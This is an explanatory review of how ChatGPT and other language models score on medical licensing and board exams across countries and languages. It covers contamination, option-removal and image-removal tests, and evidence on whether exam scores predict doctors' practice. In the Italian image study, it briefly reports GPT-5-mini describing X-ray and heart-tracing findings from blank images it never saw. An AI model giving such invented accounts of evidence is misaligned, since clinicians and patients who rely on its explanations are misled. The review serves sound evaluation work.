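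| France, plastic surgery | 2024 | ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o | 77.5% | met, with 58.7 of 100 points | 36th of 38 candidates |

The only clear failure in the table is GPT-4's on Taiwan's traditional medicine exam paper. In all the other results, ChatGPT answered at least 70% of the items correctly. Reasoning models did best, scoring 93% or more on the general exam papers in Japan and Spain, but o1 pro scored only 75% in China. No score on a specialist exam exceeds 81%. The human averages range from 57% to 90% and bear little relation to the models' scores.

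Almost any two rows in the table differ in model, language, exam paper and human comparison group at once. Studies that change one of these and hold the others constant give better evidence.

### From GPT-3.5 to the reasoning models

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Liu and colleagues did this for licensing examinations in 2024, and three other teams did so in 2025. *Evaluating the Potential and Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5 and 4.0* (Jaleel, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) also covered in-training examinations, which doctors sit during specialty training. *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* (Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025) included chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga,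 Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of results, with 120 evaluations from 41 studies.

| Meta-analysis | Literature up to | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Later OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | March 2024 | 58% | 81% | – |
| Jaleel and colleagues | July 2024 | 60.8% | 81.8% | – |
| Nouri and colleagues | February 2025 | 60% | 81% | – |
| Kasagga and colleagues | June 2025 | 56.3% | 82.7% | GPT-4o 89.4%, o1 95.4% |

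The four teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they drew on many of the same studies. At least three used the GPT-4 results for Japan's 2023 exam and China's 2022 exam. Still, the gap of more than 20 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is too large and consistent to doubt. On in-training examinations, Jaleel and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less accurate, at 72.2%, and had a smaller lead over GPT-3.5, which scored 57.7%. This fits the lower specialist scores in the first table.

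The 95.4% for o1 comes from only two studies, both of the American licensing exam in English. The best check in other languages is to compare OpenAI's reasoning models with GPT-4o on the same exam, and the gains vary widely. o1 pro did no better than GPT-4o on China's 2021 exam, and o1 gained three points on Spain's January 2025 exam. On Japan's veterinary exam o1 gained 15 points, and on the Japanese radiology board exam o3 gained 20. A reader therefore can't estimate a reasoning model's score by adding a fixed number of points to GPT-4o's. GPT-5 later reached 96% in Japan and GPT-5.2 reached 99.5% in Spain, about 15 to 18 points above GPT-4's pooled figure, though on different exams.

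Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the Japanese examination in the month it was released, but their result was published six months after the release. Wang and colleagues published their GPT-4o result on the Chinese examination 18 months after the model's release and nine months after their test. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams* lists the delay between release and publication among its limitations.

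Meta-analyses lag further because the studies they combine must be completed first. The one by Nouri and colleagues also appeared in November 2025, but it covers only studies from 2023 and 2024, and its main model, GPT-4, was 32 months old by then. None of the results in the first table comes from GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

### What the regressions can and cannot separate

Kasagga and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the examination with a meta-regression, which fits an equation to the results of many studies:

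accuracy = 83.2 + (model effect) + (examination effect).

GPT-4's estimated score on the American licensing examination is 83.2%. Compared with that examination, estimated scores are 7.7 points lower on China's, 7.3 lower on Japan's and 14.7 lower on Iran's, but 7.1 points higher on Germany's and 7.5 higher on Peru's. Scores on the British, Taiwanese, Chilean, Polish and Belgian examinations did not differ significantly from those on the American one.

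For GPT-4 on the Chinese examination, the equation gives 83.2 − 7.7 = 75.5%, close to the 73.7% in the first table. It is less accurate for newer models. With model effects of +12.1 for o1 and +12.7 for DeepSeek-R1, it predicts about 88% for both, but Wang and colleagues measured 75% for o1 pro and 96% for DeepSeek-R1. The equation adds the same model effect on every examination, so it cannot represent a model that is strong in English and weaker in Chinese.

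It also leaves a lot unexplained even for the results it was fitted to, which is what the statistic I² measures. Results differ between studies partly because true accuracy differs and partly because each study uses a limited number of items. I² is the share of the variation that comes from true differences:

I² = τ² / (τ² + *v*),

where τ² is the variance of the true accuracies and *v* is the variance that chance would typically produce.

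I², the share of variation in results due to real differences rather than chance, was 98.63% across all 120 evaluations, which is unsurprising when the pool includes both GPT-3.5 and o1. It was still 87.69% after the regression accounted for model and examination. I² does not give the size of the differences, but it can be estimated roughly. If a typical study used 300 items and found 80% accuracy, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. An I² of 87.69% then implies real differences with a standard deviation of about six points.

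Two studies of the same model on the same country's examination can easily differ by ten points, probably because of differences in prompts, images, model version and the year of the exam paper. Kasagga and colleagues also report that model and examination explain 88.99% of the original variance between studies. That figure is R², a different quantity, and the similarity between the percentages is a coincidence.

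A second regression used the examination's language as a predictor instead of the examination itself. Accuracy was 8.0 points lower in Chinese and 7.2 points lower in Japanese than in English, and 6.7 points higher in German. Nouri and colleagues found no significant differences between languages, but their language averages combine strong and weak models.

Neither analysis can isolate the effect of language, because each country's examination also differs in content, difficulty and format. All the German results come from the German licensing examination, so the +6.7 points attributed to German and the +7.1 attributed to that examination are estimates of the same effect. Models scored significantly higher on Peru's examination than on the American one, but not on Chile's, though both are in Spanish. The largest deficit was on an examination that GPT-4 read in English, because the Iranian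 researchers had translated it from Persian.

Comparisons between individual countries have the same problem. In *Sailing the Seven Seas*, ChatGPT answered 300 questions from each of six countries' licensing examinations, getting 73% right in Italy and 22% in France. Italian and French are closely related, so the 51-point gap must come mostly from the examinations. French examinations often use questions with several correct answers, and candidates must find them all. *Performance of ChatGPT in Israeli Arabic-language OBGYN national medical licensure exam* reports that GPT-3.5 scored 43.9% on obstetrics and gynaecology questions in Arabic. This result is equally hard to interpret, because the researchers could compare it only with other tests in English.

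### The same questions in two languages

Giving a model the same questions in two languages solves this problem, because the medicine and the answer key stay the same and any consistent difference in score must come from the language or the translation. The table shows such tests, most of them from the 2024 review by Liu and colleagues. The Japanese radiology result is from *Response accuracy of GPT-4 across languages*.

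| Examination | Model | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | GPT-3.5 | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| China, 100 items | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 76% |
| Poland | GPT-3.5 | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| Poland | GPT-4 | 79.6% | 79.7% |
| China, 100 items | GPT-4 | 84% | 86% |
| Iran, another set of items | GPT-4 | 81.3% | 84.3% |
| Korea, traditional medicine | GPT-4 | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Japan, radiology board | GPT-4 | 47.9% | 61.0% |
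| China, 2021 paper | GPT-4o | 75.3% | 83.5% |

GPT-3.5 did better in English every time, by up to 26 points. But when Liu and colleagues compared countries, they found no difference in its results between English-speaking countries (57%) and others (58%), evidently because differences between the examinations hid a real language effect.

For GPT-4, the gain in the review's seven tests ranged from 0.2 to 8.7 points, with a median of two. One of the seven is the Chinese test of case questions whose printed counts were hard to believe. The review gives counts of 197 and 201 out of 260, which are far more plausible and show the same tiny gain.

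Translation into English still helped a lot on some examinations. It raised GPT-4o's score on the Chinese examination by eight points, and the gain was about the same on plain knowledge items (7.5 points) as on patient cases (8.8), so the length of the Chinese case descriptions was not the main obstacle. A shortage of Chinese training text is a more likely cause. Translation can also make an item easier, because a translator who has to decide what an ambiguous term means may give the model part of the answer.

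A bad translation can lower scores. In the radiology study, GPT-4 translated the 146 Japanese items and then answered them. Its median score was 70 in Japanese, 89 in English, 64 in Chinese and 56 in German, the language that came out best in the regression. Errors in GPT-4's German translation may have caused the low German score.

Switzerland's practice questions allow a cleaner comparison between languages, because professional medical translators put them into German, French and Italian. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues gave 114 text-only items to GPT-4o and four other models, ten times each. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 87% across models and languages. The models did best in German, and the effect of language was statistically significant. Instructions in English generally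 helped, even when the question was in another language, but made little difference to the strongest models. The answer key is not public, so the models are unlikely to have learned it.

### Nine languages and newer models

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HealMed*, extended the method to nine languages and newer models. They used software to translate 1,000 English test items into eight languages, and two medical experts per language checked and revised every translation. The items include 300 multiple-choice questions, of which 75 come from Spain's MIR and 75 from Spanish examinations for various health professions. The table shows accuracy on all 300 for two OpenAI models and for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba.

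| Language | GPT-5.4 | o4-mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.7% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| German | 88.3% | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| Spanish | 88.3% | 90.3% | 73.3% |
| Portuguese | 88.7% | 87.3% | 73.7% |
| Japanese | 86.0% | 87.0% | 70.7% |
| Chinese | 85.3% | 86.7% | 71.3% |
| Thai | 87.3% | 89.0% | 71.3% |
| Swahili | 86.7% | 85.7% | 39.0% |
| Zulu | 81.3% | 80.7% | 15.7% |

The language of the question hardly affected GPT-5.4's score. In every language but Zulu, it scored within two points of its English result, and a point is three items. On the 75 MIR items, it got between 67 and 69 right in all nine languages, including Zulu. Qwen2.5-72B's scores held up in the languages of the big examinations but fell sharply in Swahili and Zulu. Its Zulu score is below what guessing would give on five-option items, so many of its replies may not have contained a usable answer.

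The same trend appears across OpenAI's models. *MED-COREASONER* (Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions on 1,505 medical items in eight languages. GPT-4o scored 81% to 83% in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and 76% in Swahili. GPT-5.2 scored 84% to 86% in the first seven languages and 82% in Swahili, roughly halving the gap between Swahili and the others.

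Scores on translated tests depend partly on the translation. The *HealMed* team ran the models on both the raw machine translations and versions revised by experts. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the revisions moved accuracy on the multiple-choice and inference items by about four to six points on average, sometimes up and sometimes down, although the experts had changed only about 5% of the words across all the languages. A gap of that size between languages may therefore come from the translation. Chen and colleagues also translated everything from English, so even the MIR items, which Spanish examiners wrote in Spanish, had been translated into English and back. Translated items also test the same medicine in every language, so they leave out the national law and local practice on which older models lost marks in Japan and China.

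Language also seems to matter more when models have no answer options to choose from. Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English Benchmarks*, tested four models on 2,892 published Brazilian case reports, prepared in matching Portuguese and English versions. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini and Sabiá-4, which was built for Brazilian Portuguese. All four scored higher in English when they had to name the diagnosis, by 7.5 to 12.1 points. Most showed no clear difference between the languages in listing possible diagnoses, recommending tests or planning treatment. Another language model marked the diagnoses, so part of the English advantage could come from the marking.

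### Does it help to work in English first?

Researchers can use a model's better English by translating the question or by having the model reason in English about the original. Gao and colleagues found that models often do better when they reason in English than in the local language, but they argue that the local language better preserves some knowledge, such as regional terms and guidelines. Their method has the model reason separately in both languages. It then uses the English chain of medical concepts as the base, adds related concepts from the local-language chain, looks up passages in a multilingual medical manual, and answers.

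With this method, GPT-5.1's average over the eight languages rose from 84.1% to 88.6%, and GPT-4o's from 81.8% to 84.2%. Some of the gain comes from looking things up in the manual. GPT-4o reached 82.3% with the manual and ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the two-language part added about two points. That is a small gain for such a complex method, and little gap remains in the main examination languages.

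### Compared with whom?

In the 2024 review by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 outscored medical students in 13 of 17 studies, and GPT-3.5 did so in four of 14. Each study had its own comparison group, and a different group can reverse the result.

On specialist board exams, GPT-4o scored 12 points above the average Turkish orthopaedic candidate and 12 below the average Japanese surgical candidate, although its own accuracy was higher in Japan. In Poland, ChatGPT scored 23 points above the average orthopaedic candidate. These gaps depend heavily on the human averages, which were 58% in Turkey and Poland and 90% in Japan. The averages don't show that Japanese surgeons know more than Turkish or Polish ones, because the exams differed and nobody took more than one.

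The same gap in points can also correspond to different ratios of errors. For every 100 items, the Japanese candidates got 10 wrong and GPT-4o got 22, more than twice as many. The Turkish candidates got 42 wrong and GPT-4o got 30, only about 30% fewer.

To judge whether ChatGPT matches doctors who became specialists, the relevant comparison is with candidates who passed, because the average of all candidates includes those who failed. The choice of group matters a lot on a hard exam. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 58% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and the pass mark is 60%, about 42% of candidates pass, and their average is about 67%. A model that scores 70% is then 12 points above the average of all candidates but only about three above the average of those who passed. On the Japanese surgical board exam, where at least 90% pass each year, leaving out those who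 failed would hardly change the average.

Results also depend on how experienced the human comparison group is. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 correctly answered 78.3% of the items on an American orthopaedic in-training examination. That put it in the 89th percentile of everyone who took the test, including junior trainees, but only about five points above the fifth-year residents' average of 73%. The comparison with fifth-year residents is a better test of whether the model knows what a finishing trainee knows. However, those residents are studying for examinations. Specialists who have practised for 20 years might well score lower on the same paper, but the studies in the first table did not test them.

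Percentiles account for an exam's difficulty, but near the top they rise less with each additional mark. According to Jaleel and colleagues' summary of results on Peru's licensing examination, GPT-3.5 scored 77% and did better than 80% of examinees, while GPT-4 scored 86% and did better than almost 90%.

The hardest human benchmark to beat is the majority vote of all candidates. On the general section of Japan's 2021 licensing paper, GPT-4 passed but scored 52 points below that vote. It would be fairer to take a majority vote of the model's answers too, but voting helps one model much less than it helps thousands of students, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes while the students make different ones. When Gao and colleagues took GPT-4o's most common answer over repeated attempts, accuracy rose only from 81.8% to 82.5%.

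## Whether a high score reflects medical knowledge

A model can score 95% on an examination in at least three ways, and a single score can combine all of them. The model may know the medicine, in the sense that it answers correctly however the question is worded. The question and its answer may have been in its training data. Or it may use clues in the options, which can point to the right one even for someone who does not understand the question.

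Researchers can tell these explanations apart because they predict different results when the test changes. A model that relies on memory should do worse on an exam paper written after its training cutoff, and it should be able to reproduce some of the questions it has seen. A model that relies on the options should beat chance when it gets the options without the question, and its score should fall sharply when the options are rewritten or removed. A model that knows the medicine should score nearly as well on a new paper, or with the options rewritten or removed. However, rewriting the options also disrupts a model that memorised the original question, so a lower score on that test does not show whether the model relied on memory or on the options.

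### Published papers as training text

National examinations are easy to collect. Japan, Poland and Spain put questions and answer keys online, and the papers keep the same layout for years, so one short program can read hundreds of them. Lasik and colleagues wrote scripts to extract questions and keys from PDF files of Poland's specialist examinations in pharmacy and laboratory diagnostics. These and the newest papers from other Polish examinations added more than 15,000 questions to their collection. They discarded only two of the pharmacy papers, because the text-recognition software misread the scans. They released the whole collection, as Kasai and colleagues had done with Japan's papers. AI developers gather training text from the web with similar programs, which can collect an examination even if the developers aren't looking for it.

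A model tested on an old exam paper may have trained on that paper. Students legitimately practise on past papers too, but examiners then give them a new one.

The cleanest way to check whether a model's score depends on having seen the questions in training is to use an exam first given after its training cutoff. This works even when the company hasn't disclosed the training data, which companies rarely do. The best example among the examinations covered so far is GPT-5, which scored nearly the same on Japan's 2019 and 2025 licensing exams.

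Testing ChatGPT on a new exam paper needs care, because papers differ in difficulty and some examiners reuse questions. A new paper also rules out only recall of earlier questions. If examiners tend to make the right option longer, they will probably do so next year as well, and ChatGPT could gain marks from that pattern without knowing the medicine.

### Rebuilding a question from its options

Most research on contamination uses English questions, above all MedQA, a set drawn from the United States licensing examination. Its test portion has 1,273 questions with four options each. GPT-4 scored 86.1% on it in 2023. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen models on it for *From Small to Large* (2026). The best score was 94.7%, shared by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, released that July, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus. They use 87.0% as the score for human experts.

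The best models now score so near the top of MedQA that the test can barely rank them. The four leading models were within a point of each other, with overlapping confidence intervals. All twelve models in the main analysis got the same 668 questions right.

Some of the remaining errors may be the examiners' mistakes. The study also used three other English question sets, for a total of 3,076 questions, and all twelve models missed the same 107. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another language model audit the answer keys, and it flagged 65 of the 107 as wrong, outdated or open to more than one answer, though no clinician has checked those results.

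To look for contamination, the researchers showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. Another language model judged whether it tested the same thing as the original. They left out the question set whose options are always yes, no or maybe. Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9% and the weakest model 9.3%. Models that rebuilt more questions tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.87.

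This looks like memory, but there is an innocent explanation. A doctor who saw the names of four thyroid drugs could often guess roughly what the examiner had asked, and a better doctor would guess better. The study's own checks favour this explanation:

- Two language-model raters read 120 of the successful reconstructions. They judged that 107 could have come from the options plus ordinary textbook knowledge, and found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. The check is weak, because the prompt had told the models not to invent patient details.
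- The researchers gave the models the first half of 180 questions and asked them to finish the text. If the models had stored the questions, naming the source should have helped. The overlap with the true ending was 22.4 out of 100 when the prompt named it and 22.3 when it did not.
- When the researchers compared models on the same question, those that had rebuilt it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly.

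On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% of the others. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 93.2% and 88.6%. Even if memory explained that whole gap, removing it would lower Luna's overall score only from 89.8% to 88.6%. This calculation assumes that Luna had not memorised the questions it failed to rebuild, which the test cannot establish. The study is good evidence against large-scale word-for-word memorisation, but weaker evidence against subtler help, such as having read paraphrases of the same question on student forums.

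Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend that test makers release new questions on a schedule and report separate scores for those published after a model's training cutoff. Their own question sets are all in English and too old to be scored this way.

### Replacing the right answer

In spring 2025, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether models depend on the answer options, reported in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the test used the 68 for which the new option was correct. These questions still required the same medical knowledge, so a model that had it should have rejected the three original options and chosen the new one.

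All six models did worse. GPT-4o fell from 60 correct answers to 42, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini from 65 to 54. DeepSeek-R1 lost the fewest, falling from 63 to 57, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B lost the most, falling from 55 to 29. (The paper's text and its results table number the models differently, so it is easy to credit GPT-4o's result to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The confidence intervals also seem to come from 74 questions instead of 68.)

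Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, repeated the swap on 1,259 MedQA questions with later models. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5 that they ran at low reasoning effort, fell from 94.4% to 72.4% when the right answer was taken away. Other changes to the options had much less effect. It scored 94.5% when the right answer was always option D, 93.1% when the options had no letters, and 93.9% when it had to name the three wrong options. The model evidently did not depend on the position of the right answer.

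As with the altered Polish questions, people might lose marks too. On an ordinary question, a candidate only has to see that one option is better than the others. Once that option is removed, the candidate must be sure that none of the remaining three is acceptable, and the second-best treatment is often reasonable. The clinician in Bedi's study apparently could not confirm the new answer for 32 of the 100 altered questions, which suggests how often this happens. No doctors sat the altered questions, so nobody knows how many marks a good doctor would have lost.

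Cocchieri and colleagues' data suggest another reason for the drop. They also gave GPT-5-mini the options without the question. When "None of the provided options" was correct, the model chose it only 3.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A model that avoids this option so strongly will lose marks on these questions even when it has the medical knowledge to answer them. The habit could still matter in a hospital, where a doctor may ask a model to choose between two diagnoses when the patient has a third.

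### What the options are worth

Given the ordinary answer options but no question, GPT-5-mini scored 44.1% on MedQA, well above chance and above the 34% that a simple program had reached on the Spanish examinations using surface features such as length. The model must have used more than length, perhaps which options belonged together or whether one was good advice in almost any case. But it may not need such cues when it can read the question.

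Removing the answer options tests more directly whether a high score reflects medical knowledge, but two studies differ on how much the options raise scores. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the average score over twelve models and three question sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. On MedQA alone, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 18 points. Cocchieri and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, lost only four points on nearly the same questions.

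The most likely reason is how the two teams prepared and marked the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal deleted the options without rewording the questions, so many still contained the phrase "which of the following". In one example, the question is which of the following is a tool used in gene editing. The keyed answer is CRISPR, but without the options, zinc-finger nucleases would be equally correct and would not match the key. Cocchieri and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question to make sense without its options, and left out the few it could not rewrite. They then matched each free answer to the closest option, and a second language model could accept an answer that matched none of them. This marking is more generous, perhaps too much so. A veterinarian who reviewed 50 of the marking decisions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study agreed with 49. This shows that the marker applied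 the key properly, but not whether the questions were fair without their options.

A little algebra shows what the two results imply. Suppose that a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without any options, and that it picks the right option for a share *g* of the rest. Its multiple-choice accuracy is then

*A* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *g* = (*A* − *k*) / (1 − *k*).

For GPT-5.6 Luna, *k* is 0.765 and *A* is 0.947, so *g* is about 0.77. Given the options, it chose the right one for about three quarters of the questions it could not answer without them, far more than blind guessing would achieve. Unfair marking of the open answers probably explains part of this, and recognition must explain part of it too. Recognition also helps people, since many doctors who cannot recall the name of a drug would know it if they saw it. For GPT-5-mini, *g* is about 0.43, close to the 44.1% it scored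 from the options alone, although that may be a coincidence.

| Change to the MedQA questions | Study | Model | Original score | Score after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right option replaced by "none" | Bedi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Right option replaced by "none" | Bedi and colleagues | o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Right option replaced by "none" | Cocchieri and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 72.4% |
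| Options removed, question reworded | Cocchieri and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 90.1% |
| Options removed, wording unchanged | Nananukul and Kejriwal | GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 76.5% |
| Question removed, options kept | Cocchieri and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 44.1% |

On these figures, a recent model keeps most of its MedQA score without the answer options, which add between four and 18 points depending on how strictly the answers are marked. The two studies' results differ for smaller models. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, each company's larger model beat its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them, which suggests that the options raise small models' scores more than large models'. Cocchieri and colleagues found that small models often did better without the options. Meta's Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 61.4% on MedQA with them and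 72.2% without. Cocchieri and colleagues' more generous marking may explain part of the difference between the studies.

### Removing the images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on English questions with medical images from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal* questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions, which could usually be answered from the text alone. Most models had also lost little without the images on Japan's surgical and radiology boards.

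The researchers then picked 175 questions from the first set that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of them right with the image and still got 37.7% right without it. Guessing among five options would give 20%. GPT-4o got 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer.

When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell from 37.7% to 20%, the score expected from guessing. The original options had therefore helped the model find the answer, either because it remembered the question or because the options formed a pattern. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and many of the questions are publicly available online. With the image, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%, since unrelated options are easy to rule out. The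 same change can make a test harder or easier, and a drop in score is hard to interpret without human scores.

Some of the other results are less convincing. When the answer options were shuffled, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the images and eight more with them. Gu and colleagues take the fall as a sign that models rely on the answer's position and suggest that the rise may be random variation, but both changes are small enough that they could easily be chance.

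In their last test with altered questions, the researchers replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a wrong option right. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that read images reliably should have changed its answers, but GPT-5 often did not. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. Newer models did modestly better on their tests.

### The same tests in Polish and Italian

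Researchers have also run such tests on examinations in other languages. In the largest, a Polish study by Lasik and colleagues, the best model lost 31 points on the altered Polish questions and 28.4 on English versions of some of the exam papers, so the language of the questions accounts for little of the drop.

*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI models, though not the largest of their time, on 60 questions from Italy's state examination for doctors that seemed to require the image. The models received each question ten times with the real image and ten times with a blank one.

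| Model | Real image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |

Felizzi and colleagues report that GPT-4o's score fell 28 points when the images were blank, largely because it refused to answer. The scoring counts a refusal as a mistake, though it is the right response to a missing scan. The drop therefore reflects GPT-4o's caution more than its ability to read images. Felizzi and colleagues nonetheless conclude that GPT-4o made the most use of the images, and they suggest models like it for work that depends on them.

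The other models answered without seeing the images. The questions may have been solvable from the text, or the models may have seen them in training, though the researchers did not check whether they had. The explanations are more worrying than the scores. In one question, the right answer was that the round shadows on a chest X-ray were electrodes on the patient's skin. Given a blank image, GPT-5-mini chose that answer and described evenly spaced shadows outside the lung, even though its explanation included the words "NO IMAGE!". In another question, it described a slow heartbeat on a heart tracing it had never received and correctly recommended a pacemaker. Both answers would have earned full marks in the examination.

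## What a pass shows about a doctor, and whether it carries over to ChatGPT

A written examination doesn't show how candidates treat patients, and a candidate who knows the medicine may still treat them badly. A medical board that relies on the result is therefore making assumptions. Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, developed an account of validity that makes these assumptions explicit. In his view, evidence must support a particular interpretation or use of a score, rather than the test itself. A pass on the same examination can therefore be a good reason to license a graduate without being a good reason to trust ChatGPT.

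### From an answer sheet to a licence

*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical teachers, describes Kane's account of validity as four inferences, any of which may be unjustified. *Using Kane’s validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* lists them as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implications.

Scoring, the step from a candidate's answers to a score, fails if the answer key is wrong or the marking is faulty, as probably happened with Poland's autumn 2020 radiology exam.

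Generalisation is the inference from a candidate's score on one exam paper to the score they would get on other papers of the same kind. One paper gives only an estimate, since a different set of 120 questions could easily change the score by several points.

Extrapolation is the inference from how a doctor answers test questions to how they will treat real patients. An examiner assumes, for example, that a doctor who picks the right antibiotic on paper will also prescribe it on a busy night shift.

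The inference called "implications" leads from expected performance to a decision, such as granting a licence. Even a board that could predict every candidate's work perfectly would have to decide how good that work must be. For example, the three rules applied to Korea's 2022 exam paper would each have passed a different number of candidates.

Extrapolation is the hardest of the four to check because researchers have to follow doctors for years after the examination, which a few teams have done.

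### What happened to the patients

Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2002), in *Association between licensure examination scores and practice in primary care*, followed 912 family doctors in Quebec, where most people speak French, through their first four to seven years of practice. The doctors had 3.4 million patients. For each standard deviation increase in a doctor's licensing score, patients had about 17 more mammograms and about three more referrals to other doctors per 1,000 people a year. Doctors with higher scores on drug knowledge also prescribed fewer drugs that were unsafe for the patient. Their rate was 12% lower per standard deviation, though the confidence interval just reaches zero.

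The study measured what doctors did, not what happened to their patients. More mammograms are probably a good sign, but an extra referral can mean either good judgement or a lack of confidence. All 912 doctors had passed their certification examination, so the study compares doctors with higher and lower passing scores and cannot show how those who failed would have practised.

Five years later, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, studied 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec, where medical regulators investigate every written complaint. Over the doctors' first 2 to 12 years of practice, regulators upheld 696 complaints against them, and about one doctor in six had at least one upheld complaint.

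The doctors had taken a written exam and, later, a practical one with people trained to act as patients. For each exam, the table shows how much higher the complaint rate was for doctors who scored two standard deviations lower, after adjustment for sex, specialty, province and country of training.

| Part of the examination | All upheld complaints | Complaints about quality of care |
|---|---|---|
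| Written: multiple-choice questions | 25% higher | 29% higher (not significant) |
| Written: clinical decisions | 51% higher | 77% higher |
| Practical: communication | 38% higher | 38% higher |
| Practical: taking a history and examining | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Practical: diagnosis and management | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Scores on the multiple-choice part, the kind of test ChatGPT usually takes, predicted complaints less well than scores for clinical decisions and communication. The clinical decision problems were 36 to 40 cases focused on points where a mistake could harm the patient. Candidates wrote their answers or chose from a menu, and they lost marks for harmful actions as well as omissions.

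This part predicted more even though its scores were less reliable (0.64, where 1 is perfect, against 0.91 for the 450 or so multiple-choice questions). Unreliable scores normally make a relationship look weaker than it is. The confidence intervals for the two parts overlap, however (3% to 50% for multiple choice, 25% to 84% for decisions), so the ranking is likely but not certain. Other evidence on this format is scarce. *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making*, about a test on diagnosing cerebral palsy, notes that earlier reviews had found no studies linking scores on such tests after a training course to later practice, then cites Tamblyn's work.

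Complaints are an imperfect measure of care, because a patient may complain about rudeness and never learn of a wrong diagnosis. The team also counted years in practice without knowing how many patients each doctor saw.

Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, studied doctors in the United States who had trained abroad. A score one standard deviation higher on a multiple-choice part of the American licensing examination was associated with a risk of death about 4% lower among the doctor's hospital patients.

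Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality*, found something similar among 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania with heart attacks, heart failure, stroke, pneumonia or chronic lung disease. Each standard deviation increase in the doctor's combined licensing score was associated with 6% lower odds of dying in hospital (confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, that is a fall from about 2.7% to 2.5%, or one to two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. A difference of that size is worth having across a whole country but is of little use for judging any one doctor. Before any adjustment, doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in the risk of death and hospitals for about 12%. The study came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the examination and has an interest in the result.

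None of this shows that greater knowledge caused the better outcomes. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* reports that British doctors with poor results in postgraduate examinations were more likely to face sanctions later. It also points out that Norcini's paper implies a causal link without discussing it. Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, reviewed 73 papers and found evidence about validity in only 24. Good scores were associated with better outcomes and fewer complaints, but no study had shown that care improved because a country introduced an examination. High scorers also get jobs in better hospitals, where patients may do better whoever treats them. Abulela's team allowed for differences between hospitals, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

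### Indonesia and Ethiopia

Evidence from countries where English is not the main language is thinner and more mixed. In *Predicting medical graduates' clinical performance using national competency examination results in Indonesia* (Utomo, Randita and colleagues, 2022), 31 senior doctors observed 209 new doctors at work over three weeks and rated their communication, professionalism and patient safety. The correlation between the written examination score and the overall rating was 0.04, which is close to zero, and the practical examination score predicted the rating no better.

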